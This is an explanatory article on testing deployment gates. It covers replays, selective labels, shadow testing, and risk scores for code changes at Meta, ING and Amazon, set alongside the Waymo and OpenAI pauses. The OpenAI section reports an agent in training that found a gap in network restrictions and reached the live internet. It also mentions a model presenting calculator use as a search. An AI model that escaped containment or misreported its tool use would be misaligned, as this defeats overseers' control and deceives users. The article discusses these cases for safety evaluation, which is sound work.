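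The headline of the first report is slightly misleading, because the order covered only California. Waymo extended the pause to its other markets voluntarily. The pause applied only to freeway driving, much as the refund company would withdraw one tool and leave the agent running. A Waymo recall in 2026 was limited in the same way. It covered only the 3,871 driving systems that could drive on freeways without a human driver, according to the recall report published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

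Waymo had to comply with the DMV's order, but the decisions around it required judgement. The DMV judged that the repeated incursions were an imminent hazard to public safety, and Waymo judged that it should stop elsewhere too. The restriction stays until Waymo shows that it has taken "effective corrective action", and the DMV decides how much evidence is enough.

That question matters because an earlier remedy had not fixed the problem. In the spring, Waymo paused freeway rides because of concerns about construction zones. It told Fox Business that it was updating its software and expected to resume soon (*Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*). The DMV said the problem continued despite an earlier restriction and the corrective steps that followed similar incidents in May. A stricter condition might require the cars to complete a set number of trips past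 construction closures without entering one. Waymo could collect this evidence in its tests with trained specialists on board, which are continuing, according to *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (EconoTimes, 2026).

### OpenAI's training pause

Before its pause in September 2026, OpenAI had a fixed rule for stopping a single training run. Under procedures that Fortune (2026) described in August, monitoring software alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run immediately, even if nobody has proved harm.

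On September 20, an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI then stopped the run, which fits the August rule, although a person could have made the same decision without it.

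The wider pause was a judgement call. In a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI says it "subsequently decided" to stop all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. ChatGPT and OpenAI's public service for developers stayed available. OpenAI also gives a reason for the pause: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". Other companies could turn this into a rule that automatically stops every system relying on a safety assumption when that assumption proves false.

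OpenAI set two conditions for resuming training: confirming that it had closed the gap, and doing more red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. The first is fairly easy to check, but the second doesn't specify what result would be good enough. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI planned to start a new run, with further measures to keep the model to its task, instead of resuming the stopped one, so it did not have to rely on a model whose training had included the escape.

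The pause ended on October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Such a system needs regular drills, since TechSpot reported in *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) that a kill switch had failed. The 35 seconds also exclude the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to halt. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release, but the outcome of each still depends on the reviewers' judgement.

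## Testing a gate by replaying past cases

The refund company wrote its rules before launch, so it has not yet seen how well they work. It can get some evidence from a replay, which means applying the fixed gate to past releases and comparing the gate's decisions with what happened.

### How to run a replay

1. Freeze the rule, with its thresholds, field definitions and instructions for matching incidents.
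2. List every release from a chosen period, including those that went well.
3. Rebuild the incident record as it stood on the day of each decision.
4. Run the gate and store its decisions before anyone looks up the outcomes.
5. Count the false allows and false blocks, weighted by the harm or delay each would have caused.

The third step guards against hindsight leakage, the use of information that nobody had at the time of the original decision. For example, the company did not know until 27 June 2026 that its fix for the wrong-account fault had held. Suppose a version with the same name search and the same fix came up for release on 10 April. Using the April record, row 2 of the company's rule holds the release for review because the fix is unproven, but using today's record, the fix counts as tested and the release gets past row 2. If today's record also includes an incident that the release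 itself went on to cause, the gate may block the release because of that incident, which would make the gate seem better at predicting incidents than it is.

Hindsight can also shape the rule itself. The company wrote row 1 knowing that a voucher agent had twice exceeded its prompt limit, so showing that row 1 would have stopped that agent proves little. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) makes the same point about software that detects intruders, where choosing a threshold on the test data gives the detector information it would not have before deployment.

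The replay needs to include releases that went well, because without them a rule that blocks everything would get a perfect score. But a recent release may look harmless only because its incidents haven't surfaced yet. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes how the payments company Stripe handles this delay in fraud detection. Cardholders can take weeks to dispute a charge, so Stripe trains a model that goes live at the end of December on payments up to September and tests it on payments from October. The refund company should likewise leave out releases that are too recent to judge.

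Counting errors without weighing them can make a poor gate look good. Suppose the replay covers 50 past releases:

| Past releases | Number | Stopped by the gate | Cost of those it stopped | Cost of those it allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused an incident | 10 | 7 | $700 in harm avoided | $2,300 in harm |
| Caused no incident | 40 | 8 | $1,200 in delays | None |

The gate stops 70% of the harmful releases but only 23% of the harm, because one of the three releases it misses was expensive. The gate would have cost the company more in delays than it saved. Injuries and privacy breaches are hard to convert into dollars, so the company should list them separately. The company also has to decide case by case whether a restriction would have prevented the harm.

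### Forecasts frozen before the outcome

OpenAI replays past conversations to forecast how a new model will behave. It takes recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, deletes the old model's last answer, has the new model write a replacement, and counts how often the new answers show misbehavior. After release, it makes the same count on real traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations and reports that forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7.

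OpenAI describes the forecasts for one model, GPT-5.4, as preregistered. According to the full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, the researchers froze the forecasts before they looked at the real rates, but the forecasts used a method they had updated after the model's release.

Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, against 7 of 13 for OpenAI's existing tests. But across all 20 kinds, it did no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest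 errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. OpenAI cautions that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A gate that used these forecasts would still need separate tests for rare, severe failures.

### Three ways to split the record

If the company uses some of its cases to write or tune the rule, it has to test the rule on other cases. How it divides the cases determines what the test can show.

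| Split | Cases kept for the test | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random sample | The gate handles more of the same |
| By time | Everything after a chosen date | The gate would have coped with what came next |
| By class | Every case in one failure class, for each class in turn | The gate stops kinds of failure its authors had not seen |

A random split inflates scores the most because near-duplicates, such as the voucher incident and its two recurrences, can land on both sides. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) measured this effect on software that detects attacks in AI agents' tool calls. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one detector scored 0.90 with a random split. It scored 0.64 when no task appeared in both the training and the test data, because it had partly learned to recognise tasks instead of attacks.

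A split by time removes much of this advantage, but a single cut-off date can give a misleading result. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) tested a detector on eight successive periods, each time training only on earlier data. The detector's average score was 0.88 out of 1 and its worst was 0.77. The initial single split gave 0.80, closer to the worst score than to the average.

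Leaving out a whole class is usually the hardest test. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tried all three splits on network attacks. One detector, a random forest, gave these results:

| Training and test data divided | Known kinds of attack caught | Left-out kind caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 100% | 76.2% |
| By time | 99.5% | 69.6% |

A second detector, XGBoost, also caught every known kind of attack under the random split, but only 40.2% of the left-out kinds. A company that tested only with the random split would have had no reason to prefer one detector over the other.

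The refund company could leave out each of its 12 failure classes in turn, although the six with a single incident would each give only one yes-or-no result. The people who write the rule can't forget an incident they have read about, so someone unfamiliar with the left-out class would have to write the rule for that test. *Escalate or Close* (2026) notes that a language model's original training, which its provider doesn't fully document, may likewise have included a left-out kind of attack. If a language model matches releases to incidents, a replay of famous failures may partly test its recall of news coverage.

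### A frozen rule applied to twelve known failures

*When documented AI failures meet a frozen non-compensatory gate set* (2026) is a rare published replay of a complete deployment rule. It comes from Ethical Alpha Audit, Walter C. Brown's project on AI in medicine and public services. A system must pass all five of the rule's gates, which cover safety, bias, calibration (whether predicted probabilities match what happens), traceability and depth of evidence.

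The replay covers 12 failures from 2014 to 2021 in seven sectors. Each case has 15 features, drawn from a total of 64 public sources. For comparison, Brown ran the rule on 12 medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared. At the rule's "moderate" thresholds, the results were:

| Cases | Rejected | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| 12 documented failures | 11 | 1 |
| 12 FDA-cleared devices | 0 | 12 |

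The missed case was Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. It passed the safety gate by only 0.05. Safety was the most common reason for rejection, with 10 failures, followed by bias with six, calibration and traceability with five each, and evidence with three.

Brown also scored the same cases with a compensatory rule, in which strengths offset weaknesses. This rule would have approved two more of the failures: Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from web searches, and Uber's self-driving test car. They scored 0.57 and 0.51 against a pass mark of 0.50. A slightly higher pass mark would have rejected both, though it might also have rejected some of the devices. The two rules disagreed on only two cases, and if they were equally good, both disagreements would favour the same rule half the time.

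### Why the result is weaker than it looks

With only 12 cases in each group, the uncertainty is large. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion from a small sample, is about 65% to 99% for failures caught and 76% to 100% for devices passed. A rule that misses a third of failures would still catch at least 11 of 12 in about one in 20 tests of that size.

Hindsight is a more serious problem. Only 4 of the 64 sources date from before deployment, and the other 60 date from after the incident. Brown froze the rule, but most of the facts used to apply it came from people who already knew the outcome. People writing about a fatal crash naturally focus on weak safety measures, whereas a reviewer before launch might have had little beyond the developer's documents. The replay therefore mainly tests whether the rule rejects systems that investigators have already described as unsafe.

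The rule's design may also reflect the test cases. Ethical Alpha Audit's *From governance principles to conjunctive deployment rules* (2026), which sets out the five gates, uses Epic's sepsis-prediction model as its illustration. That model is also one of the 12 failures in the replay.

Of the 180 feature values, 27.2% came directly from a source and 37.8% came from applying a set rule to a source. Brown filled in another 28.3% without direct evidence, and 6.7% were uncertain. A fairer test would have several people fill in the features from documents that predate each launch, without knowing which systems failed.

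The choice of cases also makes the test easier. Brown picked failures that were already well documented and compared them with devices that a regulator had already approved. A rule based only on whether the FDA had cleared the system might have done about as well. Comparing the failures with systems that looked just as risky at launch but caused no harm would be a much harder test.

Brown later ran the rule on 91 cases (61 failures and 30 FDA-authorised devices), and it made no errors. Brown attributes this result to how the cases are encoded and how the rule is structured, and does not present it as evidence that the rule predicts future failures. One reason for caution is that thin evidence may itself have made a system look worse. The 49 less thoroughly documented failures had lower average confidence in their values than the original 12 (0.38 against 0.59), yet they failed more gates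 (4.0 on average, against 2.6 for the original rejections). The project's summary also doesn't explain how a perfect score fits with the earlier Google miss.

Outsiders would need the data to settle these questions. The project page links to an archive on Zenodo, a repository for research data, but the page's table of claims lists that link as a placeholder. The code ran successfully again in a quality check in April 2026. This shows that the calculations are repeatable, but it doesn't show that another person would encode the cases the same way.

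The 12 approved devices also reveal little about how many safe systems the rule would block in ordinary use. A companion simulation, Ethical Alpha Audit's *How often do “reasonable” scoring rules approve unsafe clinical AI?* (2026), gives some idea. It generates 1,000 imaginary medical tools, of which about 210 should be unsafe under its settings. The last column follows from the other figures:

| Rule | Tools approved | Unsafe tools approved | Safe tools blocked |
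|---|---|---|---|
| Five gates | 285 | 0 | About 505 |
| Weighted score | About 627 | About 9 | About 172 |

The gates block nine more unsafe tools and about 333 more safe ones, or 37 safe tools for each unsafe one. That could be worthwhile if the nine would have killed patients, but not if they would have caused minor billing errors. The gates have less of an advantage when unsafe tools are weak in all five areas at once, because those tools' average scores are then lower too.

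### Changing one thing at a time

A company can also test the gate's own behaviour without knowing any outcomes. The simplest test is to change an input slightly and see whether the decision changes. In the 12-failure replay, changing feature values by up to 0.20 overturned none of the 11 rejections. Only the Google decision changed, at seven points according to the project's logs and eight according to the manuscript. A smaller change of 0.05, tried on all 12 cases at four levels of strictness, altered 2 of 48 decisions, both at the most permissive level. So small encoding mistakes would not have mattered much. Hindsight could still matter, because it can push many values in the same direction at once.

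The refund company's rule restricts a new version if there are 99 clean comparable releases but allows full deployment if there are 100. The company should look closely at any new version near that threshold, especially if someone could dispute which past releases were comparable.

Another test, called ablation, removes one condition and runs the gate again. Removing any single gate from Brown's rule did not let any rejected system through. Under a rule that requires every gate to pass, this means that each rejected system had failed at least two. Removing two gates did let some through:

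| Gates removed | Failures then approved |
|---|---|
| Safety and bias | Optum's health-care algorithm, the facial-analysis systems in the Gender Shades study, the UK's A-level grading algorithm |
| Safety and calibration | Google Flu Trends, Uber's test car |
| Evidence and traceability | Babylon's symptom checker |

This overlap is a useful backup only if the gates rely on separate facts. Brown lists 20 overlaps among the features, so one mistaken value might make a case fail two gates. The safety gate alone would have rejected 10 of the 12 failures, and the other four gates would have caught only one more, Babylon's.

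Ablation is just as informative for the refund rule. Without row 1, the first proposal, which relied on a prompt, would be held for review under row 2 because it had no tested safeguards. With both rows removed, it would be deployed with restrictions. Only row 3 keeps the revised version from going straight to full deployment before the agent has ever issued a refund.

The gate should also give identical decisions for identical inputs. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes software that authorises the actions of AI agents, and it treats inputs as identical only if the request, the version of the rules, the way the software reads the evidence, the thresholds and the evaluation time are all the same. The refund company can run each case twice, changing the order of the incidents the second time. If a decision changes, the gate depends on something that the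 record doesn't contain.

When the company revises its rule, it should run the old cases under both versions. The old version should reproduce the original decisions, and the new one shows which releases would now get a different decision. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest inspecting these differences before the new rule takes effect, because a small edit to the wording can change many decisions.

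In their software, removing evidence can never turn a refusal or a review into permission, which is another property worth testing for. The refund rule has this property for evidence about safeguards but not for the incident record. If someone deleted the supplier-payments incident, a version with no protection against hidden instructions could get past row 2. Deleting an incident therefore needs the same safeguards as correcting one: a log entry and a person who isn't trying to ship the release.

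### Why a gate in use loses its evidence

Blocked releases never go out, so their outcomes are missing from the record. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a court can see whether defendants reoffend before trial only if a judge releases them.

Suppose the gate allows 80 releases in a year and blocks 20, and four of the 80 cause incidents. Anywhere from none to all of the 20 blocked releases might have caused incidents too. The gate therefore stopped somewhere between 0% and 83% of the harmful releases, and more years of the same kind of records would not narrow the range.

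*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) proves a similar result for estimates of the worst losses and shows how an explicit assumption can narrow the range. For example, the company might assume that the odds of harm were at most ten times as high for blocked releases as for allowed ones. It would then expect that at most about 7 of the 20 blocked releases would have caused harm and that at least about 13 were false blocks. But the figure of ten has to come from outside the record, which is equally consistent with a hundred.

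Lenders have faced this problem for decades, because they never see whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) simulated a lender that judged its scoring model only on the loans it had accepted. The model's bad-loan rate appeared to be 1.4%, but it was 21% on a representative group of applicants.

Assuming that every rejection was right makes matters worse. Kozodoi and colleagues had data from a lender that had approved some loans at random, so they could check each method against real outcomes. They tried ten ways to train a model, and treating all rejected applicants as defaulters produced the worst model. For evaluating a model, giving each rejected applicant an estimated chance of default and averaging over many random draws cut the typical error in the estimated bad-loan rate from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. A company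 with 20 blocked releases a year has far too few cases to copy this method, but it should not count every block as an incident prevented.

The gate's own history becomes less useful for improving it. In an example from Manapat's talk, Stripe trained a fraud model, used it to block payments for a year, and then trained a replacement in the same way. The replacement did much worse, first in testing and then in use. The first model had blocked the most obvious fraud, so the second had few examples to learn from. Fraudsters had not changed enough to explain the drop.

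### What old logs can settle about a different rule

The missing outcomes also limit what a replay can establish about a change to the rule. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, study this for checks on the individual actions of a running agent. They replay each recorded run up to the first point where the new rule would act differently:

- If the rules never differ, the recorded outcome stands.
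- If the new rule would stop the run, the log shows any harm up to that point, and the company has to decide how to count a stopped run.
- If the new rule would refuse an action but let the agent try again, the log contains nothing about what the agent would do next.

Suppose the refund company considers lowering its cap from $50 to $30. It can use its logs to find every $40 refund that the new cap would block, but not to tell whether the agent would respond by making two $20 payments instead.

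Zhao and colleagues tested two "retry" gates on 7,200 recorded runs of an agent that typed commands on a computer. They would approve a gate only if they were confident that harm occurred in no more than 25% of runs and that the agent still succeeded often enough.

| Share of runs with harm | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Range possible from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Estimate if each refusal ends the run | 24.5% | 10.0% |
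| Estimate after rerunning the agent from each refusal | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live test | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Reject | Approve |

If they had taken the second row at face value, they would have approved gate 1 by mistake. The reruns led to the same decisions as the live test and took half as many agent calls as a live test would need to reach those decisions.

Development teams retry too. The refund team submitted a revised version after its first proposal failed, and a replay that treats each block as final would miss any harm the second version caused. Teams also change their behaviour when they know the rule. Zhao and colleagues' agent similarly gave up more often than the replay predicted once they mentioned the gate in its prompt.

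Their results also suggest logging when harm occurs in each run. Without that record, they could not tell whether a stop would have come in time, and the lowest level of harm they could guarantee for one gate rose from 6.4% to 15.9%. Old logs were no use for judging a new model, which reproduced none of 99 recorded runs. The company has to generate new runs for it, as OpenAI does with past conversations.

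### Recovering the missing outcomes

Before the gate takes effect, the company can run it in shadow mode, recording its decisions while people keep making the actual ones. Some releases the gate would have blocked will then go ahead, and the company can see what happens. Hindsight can't leak into the gate's decisions because the gate decides before anyone knows the outcome.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a shadow test of this kind for a model that predicts homelessness. In September 2022 the model listed 100 people at high risk, while officials kept allocating rental assistance as usual. Over the next year 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, about the share that earlier tests had predicted. The existing process had missed 17 people whom the model would have helped.

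The company can also run a blocked version of the agent in shadow while staff make the real payments, as it does with a repaired version after a rollback. In an experiment with robot software, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) found that isolated tests caught 60% of the faults detected before activation and shadow running caught the other 40%. Faulty retries appeared only in shadow, under live timing. But customers in a shadow test respond to the staff, not the agent, so the company would not see how they might exploit the agent's mistakes.

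After the gate takes effect, the company can let some borderline cases through on purpose. Manapat explains the arithmetic with invented figures. Suppose 100,000 of a million payments score above the blocking threshold, and the company lets a random 5% of them through. If 4,000 of those 5,000 prove fraudulent, the company can estimate that about 80,000 of the 100,000 were fraudulent. If another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored below the threshold, the model catches about 80,000 of 90,000 fraudulent payments, or 89%.

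A better version lets through more payments just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and almost none with very high scores. The company then weights each payment it let through by the inverse of its chance of getting through, so one with a 20% chance counts as five. It has to record that chance at the time, because it can't reliably reconstruct it later.

Releases are much rarer than payments. With 20 blocks a year, letting 5% through would mean one release a year. Releasing an agent known to follow hidden instructions just to see what happens would also be indefensible. The refund company should consider releasing blocked versions only when the possible harm is small, and run them under tight limits with daily audits. It will never see outcomes for the rest. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) explains that if a gate wrongly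 gives an option a low score and never lets it through, nothing ever corrects the score.

For those releases, the company can have independent reviewers examine a sample of blocks mixed with allowed releases. The reviewers should see only what was known on the decision date, and not what the gate decided. They can also run the blocked versions against simulated customers. This test can confirm a fault, but it can't prove that a release would have been harmless.

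A random sample gives a fair estimate of how often reviewers disagree with the gate. To narrow the range of possible harm, though, the company should pick the blocks whose outcomes could change the harm estimate most relative to the cost of reviewing them. Mansouri tested this approach on loans with known repayments, hiding some of the outcomes and then recovering about 16% of the hidden ones. Targeted selection removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty, compared with 16% for random selection.

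Reviewers may well find the gate too strict. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues had two people independently judge 150 cases based on EU and Austrian rules, without seeing the software's decisions, and the two agreed on every case. The fixed-rule systems were more cautious than the reviewers, and a language model, Gemma 4 31B, came closer to the reviewers' judgements. When reviewers disagree with a block, the refund company should identify the row that caused it and replay any proposed change on the full set of past releases, because loosening a row for one harmless version could also let through a harmful one.

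## How well past incidents predict bad software releases

The one published replay of a complete AI deployment rule began with 12 failures, and the refund company has only 40 incidents. Ordinary software offers far more evidence. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at Meta submit tens of thousands of code changes a day, and that about two in a thousand cause an outage.

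Meta also knows what caused most of its outages. Its engineers have to record the cause of every serious incident and, if software was to blame, name the change that triggered it. Most researchers who study software faults have to start from the change that fixed a fault and guess which earlier change introduced it. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* that these guesses can be very inaccurate.

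### Written rules and learned scores

People choose the conditions in a hand-written rule, as the refund company did for its four rows. A statistical model produces a learned risk score from the features that best separated harmful changes from harmless ones in the past. The company then sets a cut-off, such as stopping the riskiest 10% of changes. The cut-off is as mechanical as a written rule, but nobody chose the weights used to calculate the score, and they can change each time the company retrains the model.

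Mockus and colleagues compared the two approaches at Meta, which restricts code changes during holidays and other busy periods. Experts in each area had listed the folders where they thought changes were most dangerous, and engineers needed a reason or an approval to change anything in them. On past data, this rule would have stopped 27.3% of changes. The researchers then set two learned models to stop the same share:

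| Method | Harmful changes caught |
|---|---|
| Stopping changes at random | 27% |
| Experts' list of folders | 38% |
| Model that scores each file | 56% |
| Model that scores the whole change | 61% |

In both models, the strongest predictor was whether an earlier change to the same files had caused an incident. An engineer could easily write that condition by hand. Some of the models' advantage may therefore come from using the incident record, whereas the experts relied on their own sense of the risk.

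Learned weights can also mislead teams about how to reduce risk. In the whole-change model, more reviewers and better test coverage were associated with higher risk, probably because engineers take more care over code they already distrust. A team trying to lower its score could conclude that it should test less. Meta avoids this by choosing predictors that point to sensible improvements, which reduces accuracy only slightly because many predictors overlap.

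Meta used the whole-change model during its winter 2023 restrictions and stopped 16% of changes, some of which went ahead once the engineer gave a reason. Engineers merged 42% more changes than in the previous winter, and serious incidents fell by 52%. Meta had no control group, so other differences between the two winters may explain part of the drop.

### Meta's Diff Risk Score in 2024

Meta calls its learned score the Diff Risk Score, after "diff", its word for a code change. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes four levels of gate. Green stops nothing. The weekend gate stops the riskiest 5% of changes when fewer engineers are around to repair damage. Yellow stops the riskiest 10%, and red stops the riskiest 50% at times of heavy use, such as Black Friday. An engineer whose change is stopped can revise it, wait for the restriction to end or ask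 a manager for an exception.

The researchers trained several models on 855,282 changes from January 2022 to May 2023, of which 1,981 had caused severe incidents. They tested the models on 181,052 changes from July to October 2023, of which 305 were harmful. The existing model was a simple regression whose inputs included past incidents in the same file or folder. The best new model was a language model that took as input each change's title, test plan and code. Its inputs had no field for incident history, but its training examples were labelled by whether they had caused an incident.

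| Gate | Changes stopped | Caught by the regression | Caught by the language model | Harmful share of changes the language model stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend | 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | About 1 in 113 |
| Yellow | 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | About 1 in 140 |
| Red | 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | About 1 in 335 |

The last column is calculated from the other figures. The language model did about as well on changes from another part of Meta, where it caught 39.4% of harmful changes at the yellow level. This is good evidence that the score works across teams at one company, but weaker evidence that it works at other companies, because Meta's teams share tools and a code base. Before training on labelled changes, the language model did worse than the regression at every level, so general knowledge of code did not replace the incident record.

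### Why most flagged changes are harmless

Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes and 100 of them are harmful. Its gate flags 1,000 changes and catches 60 of the harmful ones:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |
| Passed | 40 | 8,960 | 9,000 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the flagged changes, 94% are harmless, and 40 harmful changes get through. The gate is still much better than chance, because a flagged change is six times as likely to be harmful as an average one. The trouble is that harmful changes are rare to begin with. The share of changes that are harmful is called the base rate, and it affects the result directly:

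harmful share of flagged changes = share of harmful changes caught × base rate / share of changes flagged

If 1% of changes are bad, a gate that flags 10% of all changes and catches 60% of the bad ones is right about 6% of the changes it flags (0.60 × 0.01 / 0.10). At Meta's base rate of two bad changes in a thousand, a gate that flagged and caught the same shares would be right about only 1.2%.

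The value of such a gate depends on what the company does with flagged changes. If the company in the example blocks them, it stops almost 16 harmless changes for each harmful one, so blocking is worthwhile only if an average incident does at least 16 times as much harm as a needless block. If it gives each flagged change an extra hour of review instead, reviewers spend about 17 hours for each harmful change flagged and may still miss the fault.

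Meta tested a mild response of this kind in a randomised trial on more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5%. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports that the software assigned an extra reviewer to some of the changes. Authors who tried to merge a change without approval from that reviewer or another recommended one had to give a reason. Compared with the control group, 9.56% more changes ended up below the high-risk cut-off and authors abandoned 13% more, while processing took only 0.45% longer. But the trial did not measure whether the extra review prevented incidents. The risk score is only the model's estimate, and an author can sometimes lower it without making the change safer.

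Engineers also want to know why the software flagged their work. Liu and colleagues highlighted the two blocks of code that the model weighted most heavily. In tests on changes that had caused outages, the highlights included a faulty line 54% of the time. Of 55 responses from engineers who used the feature, 48 were negative, although people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Some engineers complained that the feature highlighted test files and routine code. Hand-written rules have a clear advantage here because their output, such as "Block: row 1, voucher incident", includes the reason.

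### Looser cut-offs for changes written by AI

By 2026, Meta was also using the score to find changes safe enough to merge without human review. AI tools had greatly increased the amount of code, and reviewers were falling behind. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe the system, called RADAR. Its usual cut-offs depend on who or what wrote the change:

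| Source of the change | Changes that can qualify |
|---|---|
| AI working from an approved stored prompt | The safest 50% |
| Other AI sources | The safest 20% |
| A person | The safest 5% |

The looser cut-offs for AI make sense because the stored prompts cover well-defined chores, such as deleting unused code, and each prompt must have a good recent record. Over the previous 60 days, its changes must have caused no incidents, and people must have rejected or reversed few of them. Meta permanently bars some prompts that have caused incidents. A second language model also reads each change and must rate its confidence that the change is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher. RADAR therefore requires several conditions to hold together, including one on a learned score and one on incident history.

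The usefulness of the 60-day record depends on how many changes it contains. By the 3/n formula for clean runs, a prompt needs about 1,500 clean changes to show that its incident rate is below Meta's average of two in a thousand. RADAR caps each prompt at between 10 and 2,000 changes a day. A prompt with the highest cap could produce 1,500 changes in a day, while one with the lowest could produce at most 600 in 60 days.

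RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Engineers reversed its changes a third as often as other changes, and its changes caused incidents one-fiftieth as often. These comparisons overstate RADAR's benefit, because it takes on changes that already look safe. In the 2024 test, even without automated review, the safer half of changes had about an eighth of the incident rate of the riskier half. More reassuringly, experts who examined the incidents judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them.

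Adams and colleagues also report that safety held up after Meta loosened a cut-off from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. They give only overall incident rates, not separate rates for before and after, so this is weak evidence for loosening a gate.

### A bank's written rule against learned models

In *Learning from Change*, Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) studied ING, a Dutch bank whose regulators expect it to explain why it approved each change. ING's hand-written rule gives every planned change a score from 0 to 100, based on factors such as its complexity, the services it affects and its incident history. A score of 60 or more counts as high risk. The researchers compared this rule with three learned models on a year of data covering about 175,000 changes, 2.4% of which caused a high-priority incident. They trained the models on the first eight months, chose cut-offs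 using the next two and tested on the last two.

| Method | Share of flagged changes that were harmful | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 4% | 0.55 |
| HGBC | 2% | 0.61 |
| XGBoost | 5% | 0.71 |
| LightGBM | 2% | 0.67 |
| LightGBM with team history | 4% | 0.60 |

The ranking score is the chance that a harmful change gets a higher risk score than a harmless one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The hand-written rule scored barely above 0.5, and all three learned models scored higher than the rule.

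Kapel and colleagues prefer LightGBM because it had the highest "weighted recall", 0.91 against the rule's 0.56. But as they define it, this is the share of all changes that a method classifies correctly, and so few changes are harmful that a gate that never flagged anything would score about 0.9 or higher. If harmful changes were as common in the test months as in the whole year, the published figures imply that the rule caught roughly three-quarters of them by flagging almost half of all changes, while LightGBM caught fewer than one in ten. LightGBM's flags were also no more accurate than random flags would be if 2.4% of changes were harmful.

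The study therefore supports using learned models to rank changes, but it doesn't show that LightGBM would have prevented more incidents than the rule. The evidence for XGBoost is stronger, since it had the highest ranking score and the most accurate flags. Even so, 95% of the changes it flagged were harmless, and Kapel and colleagues recommend using the scores to decide which changes to review more closely.

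With each team's history added, such as its past incidents and its share of successful releases, LightGBM's flags became more accurate, but its ranking score fell from 0.67 to 0.60. Only about half the changes had the field that links them to this history, so some of the difference may come from testing on fewer changes. Using team history could also be unfair, because a team may have a long incident record if it does the riskiest work or reports its faults more honestly. A gate that counts that record against the team would encourage it to report less.

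### Doing without a long history

Amazon's Prime Video stops all code changes during major live events. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) presents a model intended to stop only the risky ones. The model uses 28 features of the change and the code it touches, such as how deeply the logic is nested, how many lines changed and whether the code breaks style rules. It leaves out data about developers, partly for privacy, and data about a service's past, because services change so often that old records go stale and new services have no records.

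| Data | Harmful changes caught (recall) | Harmful share of flagged changes (precision) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Video | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Public Apache projects | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

F1 combines the first two measures and is low if either is low. On Prime Video's data, a model that predicted risk from only the structure of the code had an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.57 for one that used only the size of the change. A general language model that was given six labelled examples and asked to judge each change directly had an F1 of 0.26 at best.

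The model doesn't take incident history as an input, but it still needs past incidents for training. The dataset combines 2,831 harmless changes with 149 harmful ones, which were identified from 377 reports of incidents caused by a change. A new service can use the trained model on its first day only because the model has learned from incidents in other services.

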